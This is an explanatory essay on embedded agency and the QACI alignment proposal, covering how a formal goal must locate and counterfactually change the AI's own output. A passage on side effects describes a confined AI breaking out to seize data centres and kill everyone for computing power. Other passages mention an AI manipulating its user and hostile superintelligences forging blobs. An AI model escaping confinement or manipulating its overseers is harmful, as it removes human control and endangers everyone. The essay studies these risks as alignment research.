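# Tying an AI's goal to the world that contains its own actions

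## What is missing when a goal describes the world but not the AI's own action?

A goal specification is a formal expression of what an AI is to maximize. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, hope to write one out in full. The mathematics would rank possible worlds from bad to good, and the AI would pick whichever action leads to the best one. But an AI directly chooses only its output, such as a string of bits or a motor command, and the world changes as a result. The mathematics must therefore connect the output to the world, and a designer can describe the good worlds perfectly and still leave that connection out.

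The problem belongs to the study of embedded agency, which deals with agents that are part of the environment they act on. A concrete version came up in 2023 in work on QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval), a proposal that defines an AI's goal by what a past human would have answered to a different question. Tamsin Leake's post on *QACI* that year lists what the mathematics has to find inside a hypothetical universe, including the question, the answer and the AI itself. Leake includes the AI's action only tentatively, writing that it may also be necessary to locate the action and test alternatives to it, "if we need to solve that".

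### Candidate universes and their weights

Nobody can give an AI a complete description of the real universe, so a specification of this kind covers all the universes that might be the real one. A world hypothesis is a candidate program or law that generates a whole universe. In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, Leake and Persson build their hypotheses from world-states, each of which is the complete condition of a universe at one time. The initial world-state also contains the information needed to compute all the later ones, which form branching futures in a quantum universe.

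The Solomonoff prior is the standard way to give simple hypotheses more weight than complicated ones. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes it as feeding coin flips to a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. A particular program of $n$ bits turns up with probability $2^{-n}$, because all $n$ flips have to match its bits. A 10-bit program therefore gets a weight of 1/1024 and a 12-bit program gets 1/4096. Suppose both are deterministic, both reproduce everything the AI has observed so far, and the observations rule out all other programs. Their weights stay in a four-to-one ratio, so the shorter program gets 80% of the credence and the longer one gets 20%. Any program for real physics would be far longer, but only the difference in length affects the ratio.

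This scheme contains no agent. A program generates galaxies, light bulbs, and perhaps a computer that runs the AI, all by the same rules.

### Outside the game and inside it

Demski and Garrabrant use two characters to explain why this is awkward. Alexei plays a video game, which is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, so he can go through the possible button presses and choose the best. He is a dualist agent, meaning that he stands outside his environment and interacts with it only through fixed input and output channels. Emmy is an embedded agent, meaning that she lives inside the world she wants to improve. Her next action is one more fact about that world, so she has no function to try inputs on.

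The usual method of optimization is arg max, which takes a function from actions to scores and returns the action with the highest score. Alexei can use it, but Emmy can't, at least until somebody has built that function. Demski and Garrabrant think nobody can currently describe optimization for her case, even in theory, without major type errors, which occur when one kind of object is supplied where another is needed.

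"Embedded Agency" lists four properties of an embedded agent. It has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about itself and improve itself, and it is made of parts similar to those of its environment. The first and last immediately make it harder to specify a goal. Without well-defined channels, there is no definitive list of the events that count as the AI's output. And since the AI is made of ordinary matter, the bits in its output register look like the bits in any other chip.

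Two formulas make the contrast exact. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, set them side by side, both with the same weighting by program length. Write $a$ for the AI's sequence of actions, $e$ for the sequence of its percepts (what it observes, plus any reward), and $\ell(p)$ for the length of program $p$. For a dualist agent, the weight of some percepts given some actions is, up to a constant factor,

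$$\sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a)\,=\,e} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $U$ is a universal machine that reads the actions as an input. Run the same program again with different actions and it may print different percepts. AIXI, Hutter's idealized learning agent, works like this. The alternative is a weight for the whole history, actions included:

$$\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }(a,\,e)} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

These programs print the actions and the percepts together instead of taking actions as input. A deterministic program prints the same history every time it runs.

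A world hypothesis is of the latter kind, and it doesn't even mark which parts of the world are the AI's actions. Wyeth and Hutter's histories alternate between action and percept, so a reader can tell which symbols are the actions. The same is true in Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025). *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* replaces "environments" that take actions as input with "universes" that contain the agent and its learning process. The agent predicts its own actions along with its percepts, but the actions still have their own slots in the history. A program that computes the positions of particles has no such slots. The charge in a few memory cells somewhere in its output amounts to the AI's action, and someone has to specify where in the output those cells are.

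A problem statement normally identifies the agent. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) asks for an idealized procedure that takes a description of an environment and of an agent within it and identifies the best action available to that agent. Even this demanding request lets the person who poses the problem point out the agent. Demski and Garrabrant observe that, in decision problems generally, anyone who can try out different agents has already divided the universe into an agent and a remainder "with a hole for the agent", and they think this division is most of the work. A world hypothesis does not come with such a hole. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) says that to take the map from actions to outcomes as given "would be to ignore the problem at hand".

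### What a goal can be about

How much a designer has to supply depends on what the goal refers to. In *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, Xu and Hubinger assume a boundary between agent and environment and sort everything into environmental states, observations, internal states of the agent, and actions. Four maps connect these. *Observe* turns the state of the environment into an observation, *orient* turns the observation into a new internal state, *decide* turns the internal state into an action, and *execute* turns the current environment and the action into the next environment.

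An AI needs the least information when its goal is about its own actions. Xu and Hubinger's example is twitch-bot, whose utility is 1 when it twitches and 0 otherwise. To rank its options, twitch-bot needs only a list of them, with no hypotheses about the world. This assumes that "twitch" names a command rather than the movement of a physical arm, which would make the goal one about the world. A goal that scores actions directly is useful only if the scores already reflect what the actions would lead to, so someone has to work that out at an earlier stage. QACI produces a goal of this form, an action-scoring function, and relies on the answer to its counterfactual question to supply good scores.

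When a goal is about states of the world, *execute* is indispensable. The paperclip maximizer, a stock example of an AI with a simple and disastrous goal, gets its utility from the number of paperclips in the environment. In Xu and Hubinger's version, it acts through keystrokes and a mouse and observes through a screen of 1080 by 1920 pixels. They define *execute* in a single line, as the way keystrokes and mouse actions interact with the computer. Without that line, the number of paperclips would still be well defined, but it would no longer depend on what the AI types.

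A goal about observations also requires locating the AI in the world, though it looks easier because the AI receives its observations directly. A game-playing agent that values seeing a high score can read the current score without any theory of where it sits in the universe. To rank actions, however, it needs to know what it would see after each one. This takes *execute* followed by *observe*, so the specification must locate both where the AI's output leaves and where its input enters. If an agent cares only about an internal state, such as being happy, the specification also needs *orient* and the location of the agent's memory.

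A mixed goal has the requirements of each of its parts. For example, a utilitarian who also refuses to lie can rule out some actions without knowing their consequences, but needs to know the consequences of the rest to rank them.

Xu and Hubinger list among their framework's problems that the boundary between agent and environment is "part of the map, not the territory". A designer can use their typology to identify which maps a goal depends on, but the typology assumes that *execute* is available, and nobody has *execute* for an embedded agent.

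### A lamp at noon

Suppose the AI's goal is unambiguous and concerns only the world, namely that the lamp in a certain room is on at noon. Let $V(w)$ be 1 if the lamp is on at noon in universe $w$ and 0 otherwise, and suppose the designer has specified $V$ so that it picks out the correct lamp and the correct noon in every world hypothesis. The AI writes a single bit at 11:59. The two programs from before remain, the 10-bit program with a weight of 80% and the 12-bit program with a weight of 20%. In the 10-bit program's universe, the wiring is sound, the AI writes a 1, a relay closes and the lamp is on at noon. In the 12-bit program's universe, a fuse has blown, the AI writes a 0 and the lamp is off.

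The expected value of the goal is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The AI's action doesn't appear in this sum, so the result is 0.8 whichever bit the AI considers writing. The options tie under arg max, so the calculation can't determine which bit the AI should write.

The specification lacks two rules. The first, *finding the action*, picks out the place in each universe where the AI's output sits. This rule is enough to determine that the AI writes a 1 in one universe and a 0 in the other, but each universe still contains only one action and one outcome. The second, *changing the action*, produces for each universe the one that would have existed with the other bit in that place. Filling in the two right-hand columns below requires both rules.

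| World hypothesis | Weight | Bit the AI writes | Lamp at noon | Lamp if the bit is 1 | Lamp if the bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-bit program, wiring sound | 80% | 1 | on | on | off |
| 12-bit program, fuse blown | 20% | 0 | off | off | off |

Now writing a 1 scores 0.8 and writing a 0 scores 0, and the AI has a reason to write the 1. In general,

$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_{h} \text{weight}(h)\cdot V(\text{the universe of } h \text{ with the AI's action set to } a)$$

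and everything difficult is in the words inside the brackets.

The rule for finding the action and the rule for changing it can each fail while the other works. If the first rule picks out a log file that records the AI's output instead of the register that drives the relay, changing the log entry does nothing to the lamp, so both bits score 0.8 and are tied again. More than one place may also fit the rule, since a large universe can contain copies of the AI, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that copies are one way for an agent to lose its well-defined channels. If the first rule finds the right place but the second swaps the 1 for a 0 and also mends or blows a fuse, the score measures the effect of the fuse as well as the bit.

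A tempting shortcut is to skip the changing and compare the universes as they stand. In the universe where the AI writes a 1 the lamp is on, and in the universe where it writes a 0 the lamp is off, so the 1 wins with a score of 1 against 0. The choice is the same as before, but the score of 1 is too generous. It credits the action with a sound fuse, which the AI had no hand in. The shortcut also needs the surviving universes to disagree about what the AI does. If they all contain a 1, there is no universe to consult about the 0, and Soares and Fallenstein observe that a deterministic procedure in a deterministic environment selects exactly one action. (Demski and Garrabrant's five-and-ten problem shows how badly this can go: an agent that reasons by proof about its own choice may take a five-dollar bill over a ten.)

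The shortcut is one of several proposals for how to change the action. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* compares three decision theories by how much of the known world each one alters to fit a different action. Evidential decision theory, which the shortcut is based on, makes large changes, causal decision theory makes minimal ones, and functional decision theory falls in between.

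Even if the goal mentions only lamps, a capable AI could at least partly work out for itself that its output drives the relay, because which register feeds which wire is an ordinary empirical question. Demski and Garrabrant also grant that an agent that sometimes acts at random, and plays similar games often enough, can learn realistic expectations about actions it would not normally take. But Leake and Persson's one-shot AI runs once, outputs one action and halts, so it cannot learn from repeated games. More data would not settle how to change the action anyway. Demski and Garrabrant stress that the confusion arises even when everything about the world is known and the agent has only to choose the larger pile of money. If the specification doesn't settle this, the answer will depend on what the builders put into the AI's decision procedure, perhaps without noticing, and two AIs with the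 same goal and the same world hypotheses could then choose different actions.

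## How does the QACI proposal define a goal, and why does it leave the action out?

QACI belongs to a family of proposals called indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The reference entry *Indirect normativity* describes the approach as specifying an AI's values by pointing to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions, instead of writing the values down. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) turned the idea into a precise goal. To his knowledge, it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without caveats, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

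The difficulty with the action shows up in this tradition too. *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a world as how good the author would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection, and says the AI should perform the action $a$ that maximizes expected utility given "do($a$)". The paper then points out that nobody has said how to interpret "do($a$)", which is the same gap as in the lamp example. Its remedy is to let the AI work out decision theory for itself.

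Leake proposed a similar approach in a 2022 post, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*. The designers would start from a real question and answer that a user had stored in the past. For each world hypothesis, the method would search for simple ways to replace that question with another and read off the new answer. The new answer would be a function, which the AI would evaluate on the world hypothesis and each action it might take. Leake was pleased that this required solving fewer problems than expected, because the past user could choose the decision theory and deal with embedded agency.

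In *Orthogonal*, the launch announcement for a European nonprofit of the same name, Leake called QACI the organization's main agenda and expected significant progress within "months to years". Leake and Persson's full formalization followed in 2023.

### From a random file to a score

Leake and Persson set out the mathematics in one post, and in a companion post Leake has characters from the anime *Evangelion* derive it at a whiteboard. Both posts rely on blobs. A blob is a string of bits stored somewhere in the physical world, and it is used in the mathematics to mark that place.

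Before the AI exists, someone generates a large random file on a computer. This file is called the question blob, although it doesn't contain a question. It only has to be unlikely to appear anywhere else. Two random 1,000-bit files match with a probability of $2^{-1000}$, or about $10^{-301}$, and Leake imagines files of several gigabytes.

A person then opens the file. If it looks random, no reply is needed. If it contains a message, the person spends about a week writing a reply and stores it on the computer too. In the real world the file is random, but the goal is defined by the reply the person would have written if it had contained a message.

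The designers also store two large bodies of data, which Leake and Persson call observations. The designers produce one before the question blob and the other after it, but before launching the AI. The contents would probably include an explanation of QACI, the AI's own code, a copy of Wikipedia and a language model, with newer material in the later observation. The observations help the AI work out which candidate universe is ours, and they place the question before the AI's launch. Leake cares about this order because an AI that put its questions to a living user could manipulate the user into giving the answer that made its job easiest.

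The mathematics finds the question blob in a candidate universe and replaces it with a real question, followed by enough zeros to fill the blob. Leake and Persson suggest something like "return a good scoring of actions", which takes up 256 bits (32 characters at eight bits each). The mathematics then runs the altered world forward and searches it for the person's reply. The reply is marked by a signature, a long string attached to the text that would be hard to produce by accident.

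A week is little time to work out what a powerful AI should do, so the person can also reply with a formula that sends another question to an earlier self, who gets a new week and the notes so far. Leake imagines large networks of such weeks, with enough redundancy that the work continues even if a truck hits the person during one of them. Since all this happens inside a mathematical definition, a reply can include a calculation that no computer could finish, and the next week can begin with the result.

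The process ends when a reply, read as mathematics in an agreed formal language, evaluates to an action-scoring function. This function assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each action in a finite set of bit strings. Replies that don't evaluate to such a function contribute nothing.

The universe branches, so the same question may get different replies. Suppose the search finds two valid replies with weights of 0.007 and 0.003. Leake and Persson rescale these to 0.7 and 0.3, so that the place where the question was found doesn't lose weight because its replies are hard to find. If the first reply gives an action 0.9 and the second gives it 0.4, the action's average score is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. The AI tries to find an action that scores as high as possible, and the operators carry it out. Leake suggests the action could be a Linux command.

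### What the mathematics looks for

The top-level expression sums over candidate universes and over the possible locations of the blobs within them, again giving more weight to simpler possibilities.

| Item | What it supplies | Where the mathematics samples it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial world-state | A candidate universe and the information needed to compute its future | Top level |
| Location prior | Shared information about reading data out of physics, such as how to extract a particular laptop's memory | Top level |
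| Location of the earlier observation | A world-state before the question | Top level |
| Location of the later observation | A world-state after the question | Top level |
| Location of the question blob | The place where the new question goes | Top level |
| Location of the answer | The reply to the new question | Inside each query |
| Location of the AI's action | The place where the AI's output enters the world | Nowhere |

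Leake and Persson use the phrase "AI-action location" once, when they explain the rescaling of replies, but their list of variables includes no such location.

Write $s$ for one combination of the five items sampled at the top level, $m(s)$ for its weight, and $P(f \mid s)$ for the rescaled weight of the action-scoring function $f$. If the scores are simply averaged (Leake and Persson also consider a bargaining rule), an action $a$ is ranked by

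$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_{s} m(s) \sum_{f} P(f \mid s)\, f(a)$$

The AI's action appears only as the input to $f$. In the lamp example, the action appeared inside the universe, and the score depended on what happened there after the bit changed. Here the universes are used only to produce $f$. Arg max works on this expression because $f$ can give different actions different scores without any candidate universe being altered to contain a different action.

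Leake and Persson write that a fancier scheme could also locate the AI's returned action, or its code as it runs, to "tie more tightly" the other locations to the AI. They doubted that this would do much about the failures that worried them, which involve the mathematics picking out the wrong blobs.

Leake is more open to the idea in the companion post, which lists tying the world-state of the question to the world-state of the AI's action as a possible defence against hostile superintelligences that forge blobs. Leake notes that the method for finding blobs can certainly find the AI's action, and can produce worlds in which the action is different. Leake also warns that the idea may be dangerous to share, so even if no follow-up has been published, someone may still have pursued it.

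### One action, scored directly

Leake considers embedded agency early in the dialogue. One character suggests asking the AI for whatever output would make its predicted stimuli look like a nice world. When asked what would happen if an AI succeeded at this, the character realizes that it would tamper with its inputs. The better request, borrowed from an earlier proposal called PreDCA, is to look at the whole universe, notice that the AI is somewhere inside it, and ask what that AI should do. This request requires a place for the action, but a few pages later, two design choices remove the need for one.

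The AI runs only once. An ordinary agent acts, observes, updates its beliefs and acts again, and a theory of embedded agency has to cover all of these steps. Leake expects the AI's single action to build and launch a better AI, which would do the remaining work.

Running once does avoid some problems, such as keeping a goal stable while the AI learns. It doesn't remove the need to connect the action to the world, as the AI in the lamp example also wrote just one bit. *You Only Get One Shot*, a short essay on embedded agency, even suggests treating every embedded agent as a series of "actor-moments". Each gets one action and then becomes part of the world's history. On this view an agent that updates its memory is building its own successor, in a small way, and a one-shot AI that launches another AI is doing the same thing on a larger scale. Its single action is a plain case of embedded agency.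 (The essay explicitly sets aside the question of what counts as an act.)

Scoring actions instead of worlds is the more important choice. The AI receives a fixed expression that takes no input, so its actions can't change the true scores. The AI doesn't have to know that the mathematics refers to the world it lives in, and Leake says that, conceptually, nobody tells it. It receives a mathematical problem and outputs its best guess at the solution.

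Leake and Persson could have asked the person for a utility function over worlds, but they saw no benefit in it, with one possible exception. An AI that cared about worlds might give little weight to the hypothesis that it is in a hijacked simulation, because it could not steer much of the future from there. They were not sure how to arrange this, or whether it would help. It would also require the link that QACI leaves out, since an AI can't judge how much of a world's future it could steer without knowing where its action enters that world.

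### What the answerer would have to work out

In QACI, the person who answers provides the scores. Neither Leake nor Persson makes the argument that follows, which is an analysis of the construction.

If the person in the lamp example knows that the AI's bit drives the relay, the reply can be a function that gives 1 to the bit 1 and 0 to the bit 0. The person needs only ordinary knowledge of the building, not a formal rule, to find the action and imagine it being different. This is an advantage of delegation, because people are fairly good at judging what would happen if somebody flipped a switch, even though nobody has a satisfactory theory of how an embedded agent should make such judgments.

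A list of scores is impractical when the action is a program. With a million bits there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible actions, so the person needs a general rule, such as a formula that calculates the consequences of each action. That formula has to find the AI's output in the world and change it, so it needs both of the rules the designers left out.

The other option is to ask a further question about each action, "How good would it be if the AI output this?", and use the number in the reply as the score. A blob of several gigabytes can easily hold a million-bit program. The link between action and world would then depend on human judgement instead of a formula. But the program may be the code of a superintelligent successor, which nobody could evaluate by reading it for a week. Over many weeks, the answerers would have to develop a theory of what such a program does once it runs, and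 that theory would have to deal with embedded agency.

An answerer who expected random data but finds a message can conclude that they are in an altered world. The AI whose actions need scoring will act in the future of the original world, where the file was random and nobody answered anything. A good reply must therefore score actions by their effects in the original world, rather than in the one where the answerer is writing.

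The formalization does give the answerers the means to build the link themselves. Their replies can use the initial world-state and the question's location, and restoring the original random string recovers the original world-state. A scoring function could start from that state, run forward to the AI's launch, find the AI's output and substitute another.

Leake advises a person who makes such a discovery to reason about the world in which the calculation takes place and try to steer that world, and claims to be able to do so personally. The scheme also requires the person to be right about how the two worlds are connected.

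Leake also expects the successor to do some of the work. He reasons that the first AI will understand that the next AI needs embedded agency, because the first AI is looking for the action that would maximize utility when someone inserts it into the world. This reasoning assumes an AI with a goal about worlds, but Leake adopts action scoring immediately afterwards. Under action scoring, the first AI has a reason to prefer a well-designed successor only if $f$ gives that successor a high score. The successor may know far more about embedded agency than any human, but the answerers' function still has to score good successors above bad ones before anyone launches one.

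Delegation can still make sense, because someone with thousands of weeks and unlimited mathematics might solve problems that the designers can't. But the designers can't inspect the solution. If the answerers adopt a poor account of what it means for the AI to act differently, that account goes into $f$ and the AI optimizes for it.

### Effects that the score doesn't cover

QACI scores only the action an AI returns, but the AI also affects the world while it computes. It uses electricity and memory, and a capable one might exploit flaws in its hardware or software to reach other machines.

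Suppose the AI can find an action worth 0.80 using only its own computer, but could find one worth 0.95 if it broke out and took over several data centres. It would choose to break out, because $f$ doesn't include the damage done along the way. Leake writes that such an AI would take over the world and kill everyone to get more computing power if it could.

The designers therefore have to confine the AI so tightly that its output is the only way it can predictably steer the world. Leake accepts this and lists better confinement as an open problem, alongside the alternative of an AI whose goal also covers its side effects. Locating the output would not alone provide that alternative, because swapping one output string for another leaves the computation that produced it unchanged, so the same break-out would occur in every world being compared.

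Confinement also conflicts with other parts of the plan. Leake points out that an AI could always ask humans for help in making good guesses about an uncomputable goal, and Leake and Persson consider an observation that fetches material from the internet whenever the AI looks something up. To the AI, this would look like reading a fixed mathematical object, but each lookup sends a request from its computer to the outside world, and the choice of requests is another output that nobody scores. Leake concedes that security concerns probably make the idea unworkable.

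### Objections to the whole approach

One reader of the dialogue objected that an AI this constrained would probably have to be strongly superintelligent to work at all. The reader wanted a system that is useful at modest ability, with a "capabilities dial" that people could turn up just far enough. Orthogonal answered this kind of worry by saying that action scoring helps, since a weaker AI could return something modest, such as a textbook or readable advice. That is plausible for the output, but the AI would still have to guess how a person would score that textbook after a long series of imaginary weeks, and a weak AI might guess badly.

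Others object that nobody could compute such a goal. *The formal goal is a pointer*, a defence of QACI from April 2024, replies that nobody has to, because a sufficiently capable AI will learn what humans value as part of learning about the world, and the goal only has to point to those values unambiguously. Leake makes a related point with an example. Anyone can make a sensible guess about whether one of the characters is more likely to be thinking about his father or the pope's uncle, without simulating the universe from the Big Bang.

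Some readers doubted that human values can be expressed in mathematics. One said that moral judgement depends on fuzzy recognition that no simple formula captures, and another said that no equation specifies how a robot should rescue someone from a burning house. The pointer argument addresses much of this, because the designers write down a way to find a person rather than a theory of ethics. The final reply must still be a formula, but it can consist largely of further questions to the same person.

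The choice of that person matters a great deal. In the discussion of the 2024 post, a commenter brought up Mao Zedong and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and asked whether they had the wrong values or had the right ones and made mistakes. The post's author was 60% confident that nearly everyone would converge on the same values given enough rationality and a good decision theory, and admitted that the choice of person would be a huge problem otherwise. The author took comfort in the likely candidates being alignment researchers, who the author said tend to be altruistic. The commenter replied that people could have said the same of Bankman-Fried before FTX collapsed.

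The commenter also asked how an AI would avoid a catastrophic mistake while it was still too limited to understand its goal. The author had no solution ready and suggested adapting a principle of doing no harm. The problem is more pressing for a one-shot AI, which gets no second action to correct a bad guess. The author also said that decision theory has to go into the utility function, unlike moral uncertainty, which the AI could handle. In QACI, that means it goes into the answerers' scoring function.

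Leake and Persson believed in 2023 that their formalization had "most critical details filled in", but some of the remaining details are large. The signature function exists only as a list of requirements, including that people can compute it and the AI can't, and Leake was not very confident in the proposed model of physics. Orthogonal's *the qaci alignment plan table of contents* has separate headings for the problem of locating blobs and for how a formally aligned AI would run over time. The 2024 defence acknowledges that QACI has "lots of problems" and adds no mathematics for the AI's action.

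## How could a specification find the AI's action and swap it for another?

QACI uses a general method for finding a string of bits and replacing it with another to change the question in a hypothetical universe. If Leake is right that the same method "can totally locate the AI's action", it would supply both rules missing from the lamp example.

### Splitting a world and rebuilding it

Leake first develops the method for Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A single row of eight cells is enough to show how the method works. Suppose the complete world-state is 10110100 and the blob is 01, stored in cells 2 and 3.

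The method uses two programs. The first, $f$, splits a world-state into the blob and everything else, which Leake and Persson call $\tau$. Here it returns 01 and the six remaining cells, 110100. The second, $g$, builds a world-state from a blob and a remainder. Given 01 and 110100, it returns the original world. In counterfactual insertion, $g$ receives a different blob with the same remainder, so given 11 and 110100, it returns 11110100.

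The pair must also pass a round-trip test. After $g$ writes any blob of the right length into the world, $f$ must read back that blob and the same remainder. A program that ignores the world and always returns 01 fails, because it would still return 01 after $g$ had written 11. Leake's 2022 post, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, had a similar pair of functions but no such test. Leake conceded that the reading function would return garbage in most other worlds, and hoped that the pairs that worked would outweigh the noise.

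Nobody has to write $f$ and $g$, because the mathematics covers all pairs of programs that find the blob and pass the test, and gives each pair a weight. In the eight-cell world, a second pair that reads cells 5 and 6 also passes, because those cells hold 01 too. When this pair writes 11, the world becomes 10111100 instead of 11110100. The two pairs are about equally simple.

A longer blob makes such coincidences rarer. If the cells are random, any particular stretch of $n$ cells matches a given $n$-bit blob with probability $2^{-n}$. A row of $N$ cells has $N-n+1$ such stretches, so the expected number of accidental matches is

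$$\frac{N-n+1}{2^{n}}$$

For a two-bit blob in eight random cells, this is 7/4, or 1.75. The numbers below are for a one-terabyte disk full of random data, which has about $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits.

| Length of blob | Chance of a match at one place | Expected accidental matches on the disk |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1 in 65,536 | about 122 million |
| 32 bits | 1 in 4.3 billion | about 1,860 |
| 64 bits | 1 in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | about 0.0000004 |
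| 1,000 bits | 1 in 10³⁰¹ | about 10⁻²⁸⁸ |

So a question blob of several gigabytes is safe from accidental matches, at least as long as $f$ reads cells in the ordinary way. But $f$ can be any program. Cells 7 and 8 hold 00, and a program that flips the second bit it reads will "find" 01 there. If $g$ makes the same flip when it writes, the pair passes the round-trip test. With a suitable list of flips, a program can "find" any blob in any place. But the program has to include the list, which is generally as long as the blob, so finding a long blob this way generally takes a very long program.

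This is also why Leake doesn't let the location prior (the shared information about reading data out of physics) draw on the observations. If it did, the programs could return the observations as constants instead of finding them in the world. A program could read a stretch of empty memory and turn it into the observation with almost no added complexity.

### What gives a location its weight

Suppose a pair $(f,g)$ finds the blob in world-state $\omega$ and leaves the remainder $\tau$. In slightly simplified notation, Leake and Persson give this location the weight

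$$K(f,g \mid \xi)\cdot \delta(\omega)\cdot \frac{1}{2^{n}}\sum_{b'} \frac{\text{SimilarPasts}(\omega,\ g(b',\tau))}{R(g)+R(f)}$$

where $b'$ runs over all $2^n$ possible replacement blobs.

Given the location prior $\xi$, $K(f,g \mid \xi)$ is larger for simpler pairs of programs. Leake scores the two programs together so that information they both need, such as how a certain laptop stores bits, counts against them only once. The remainder adds no penalty, however large it is, because otherwise every location would be penalized for a description of the rest of the universe.

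$\delta(\omega)$ favours matches that are near in time. The search runs over a distribution of world-states, usually the futures of a state already located mathematically, and keeps only the matches with the most mass for each pair of programs. Leake and Persson suggest weights that fall with the square of the number of steps, so a state 9 steps away gets 100 times the weight of one 99 steps away. They want the search to pick the genuine blob over any copies forged later. This relies on mass falling with time, but when the world branches, a late state on a heavy branch may outweigh an early one on a light branch.

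$R(g)$ and $R(f)$ are the numbers of steps the programs take to write the replacement and read it back. Other things being equal, a pair that takes a million steps gets a thousandth of the weight of one that takes a thousand.

SimilarPasts measures how much history the changed world shares with the original. For each earlier state, it multiplies three numbers: the state's weight, the degree to which the original world lies in its future, and the degree to which the changed world does. It then adds up the products. Suppose a universe splits evenly into two and each half splits evenly again. If we ignore the discount for time, the intermediate state shared by two final states from the same half contributes 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 to the sum. For two final states from different halves, neither intermediate state contributes anything, because neither leads to both final states.

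The method needs this last factor because the round-trip test is weak. Leake says the test leaves $f$ and $g$ a lot of freedom, "perhaps too much". In the eight-cell world, the *plain pair* stores the other six cells as they are. A *tied pair* could store the fact that cell 1 differs from cell 2 instead of storing cell 1's value. When this pair writes 11 into cells 2 and 3, cell 2 becomes 1, so $g$ sets cell 1 to 0 to keep them different, which gives 01110100. Reading that back gives 11 and the same remainder, so the tied pair passes the test too.

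Both pairs keep "everything else" fixed, but they describe it differently. The tied pair is a small version of the swap that changes the AI's bit and also blows a fuse. It gets a slight simplicity penalty because it takes a few more instructions. SimilarPasts can penalize it much more heavily, but only in some universes.

### An action that nobody knows yet

The method takes the question blob as an input. The designers generate and keep this file, so they can copy its bits into the mathematics before the launch. They can't do this with the AI's action, because they don't yet know what it will be. The AI's program and inputs may already determine its output, but designers who could work out that output wouldn't need to run the AI.

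A specification could search for each possible action in the universes after the launch. But a 16-bit action would appear in many places in the machine, and the method might even find it in the right place at the wrong time. For example, if the operating system sets the output register to zeros before the AI starts, an action consisting of all zeros would match too soon. Because the method favors early matches, it would select a moment before the AI has done anything.

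Making the action longer does little to prevent false matches if the action is predictable. The command "reboot" is 48 bits long in the usual encoding, and a terabyte of random data would contain only about 0.03 copies of it on average, but an ordinary Linux machine has it in manuals and scripts as soon as the system is installed. A million-bit program would rarely turn up by accident, but the AI may keep drafts of it in working memory, next to drafts of programs it considered and rejected, and none of those drafts is the action.

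One repair is to find a long, known pattern and define the action's position relative to it. In the eight-cell world, suppose the AI's code is 1011, which occurs only in cells 1 to 4. If the specification defines the action as the two cells after the code, the action is in cells 5 and 6, and replacing it with 11 gives 10111100. Cells 2 and 3 are no longer a candidate because they are part of the code.

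In QACI, the observations could play this role. Leake and Persson expect to put the AI's code in them, and they already use the observations to narrow down where the question is. The AI would not have to output anything long or unusual.

But "the next two cells" has no simple equivalent on a real computer. The operating system copies the code from disk into memory, the processor runs it, and the output passes through several buffers before it has any effect. Someone has to specify which buffer holds the action. If the designers leave that to a search for the simplest rule, the search has no known action to check its results against, and any writable stretch of memory passes the round-trip test. The code also probably appears in more than one place. A long random string is unlikely to recur by chance, but it can be copied, and any observation that contains the AI's code is a second copy.

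The other repair is to let the search range over every candidate action. QACI does this for the answer, which the designers don't know in advance either. The mathematics considers every possible reply and weights each one by how easily it can be located. Without some further mark this would be useless for the action. A random $n$-bit place matches any one candidate with probability $2^{-n}$, but there are $2^n$ candidates, so

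$$2^{n}\times 2^{-n}=1$$

and every place matches exactly one of them. Making the action longer no longer helps at all. In the eight-cell world, all seven pairs of neighbouring cells qualify.

The signature restores the answer's protection against chance matches. Leake and Persson compute it from the question and the reply, and make it $2^{31}$ bits long, or about 268 megabytes. A place that matches some reply by chance would also have to hold the right signature, which has a probability of $2^{-2^{31}}$ for random data. A signed action would be just as easy to recognize.

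The AI can't sign its own action, though, because the signature function has to be too hard for the AI to compute. One suggestion is to use a function that requires a quantum computer and restrict the AI to classical ones. The operators could instead sign the AI's output after it halts and before they run the output. The specification would then locate the signed file, not the AI's register. Replacing that file would affect the lamp only if the machine that carries out the command reads the signed file rather than the unsigned original. If it does, the specification can find the action, but the action is now what the operators certify rather than what the AI writes.

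### Random bits and computed bits

Even if a designer solves all of this and the method finds the right place, what it means to replace the bits there still depends on how those bits got there.

If the question blob comes from a quantum measurement, and the universe branches as the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics describes, then other branches contain the other possible files. Inserting a question can mean finding the branch where the random file happened to be that question. Nobody has to alter anything, and that branch has exactly the same history as the original until the measurement.

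For this to work, the whole file has to be random. Suppose a designer instead uses a pseudo-random generator to compute a gigabyte file from a 256-bit quantum seed. The branches then contain at most $2^{256}$ of the $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible files. A file that begins with a readable question and continues with zeros is almost certainly not among them.

A deterministic AI, like the pseudo-random generator, gives the same output on every branch if its code and inputs are the same, so there may be no branch on which it acts differently. Unlikely quantum accidents could change its action, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in the output register. But the hardware has failed on those branches, so they are a poor guide to what would happen if the AI acted differently.

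The program $g$ can still build the changed world-state even if no branch reaches it, but Leake and Persson's formula for SimilarPasts then gives that state zero weight. In the table below, a "random" blob takes all four possible values on different branches while the other six cells stay the same, and a "computed" blob has only its actual value, 01.

| Pair of programs | World after writing 11 | Worlds reached by some branch, random blob | Worlds reached by some branch, computed blob |
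|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pair | 11110100 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
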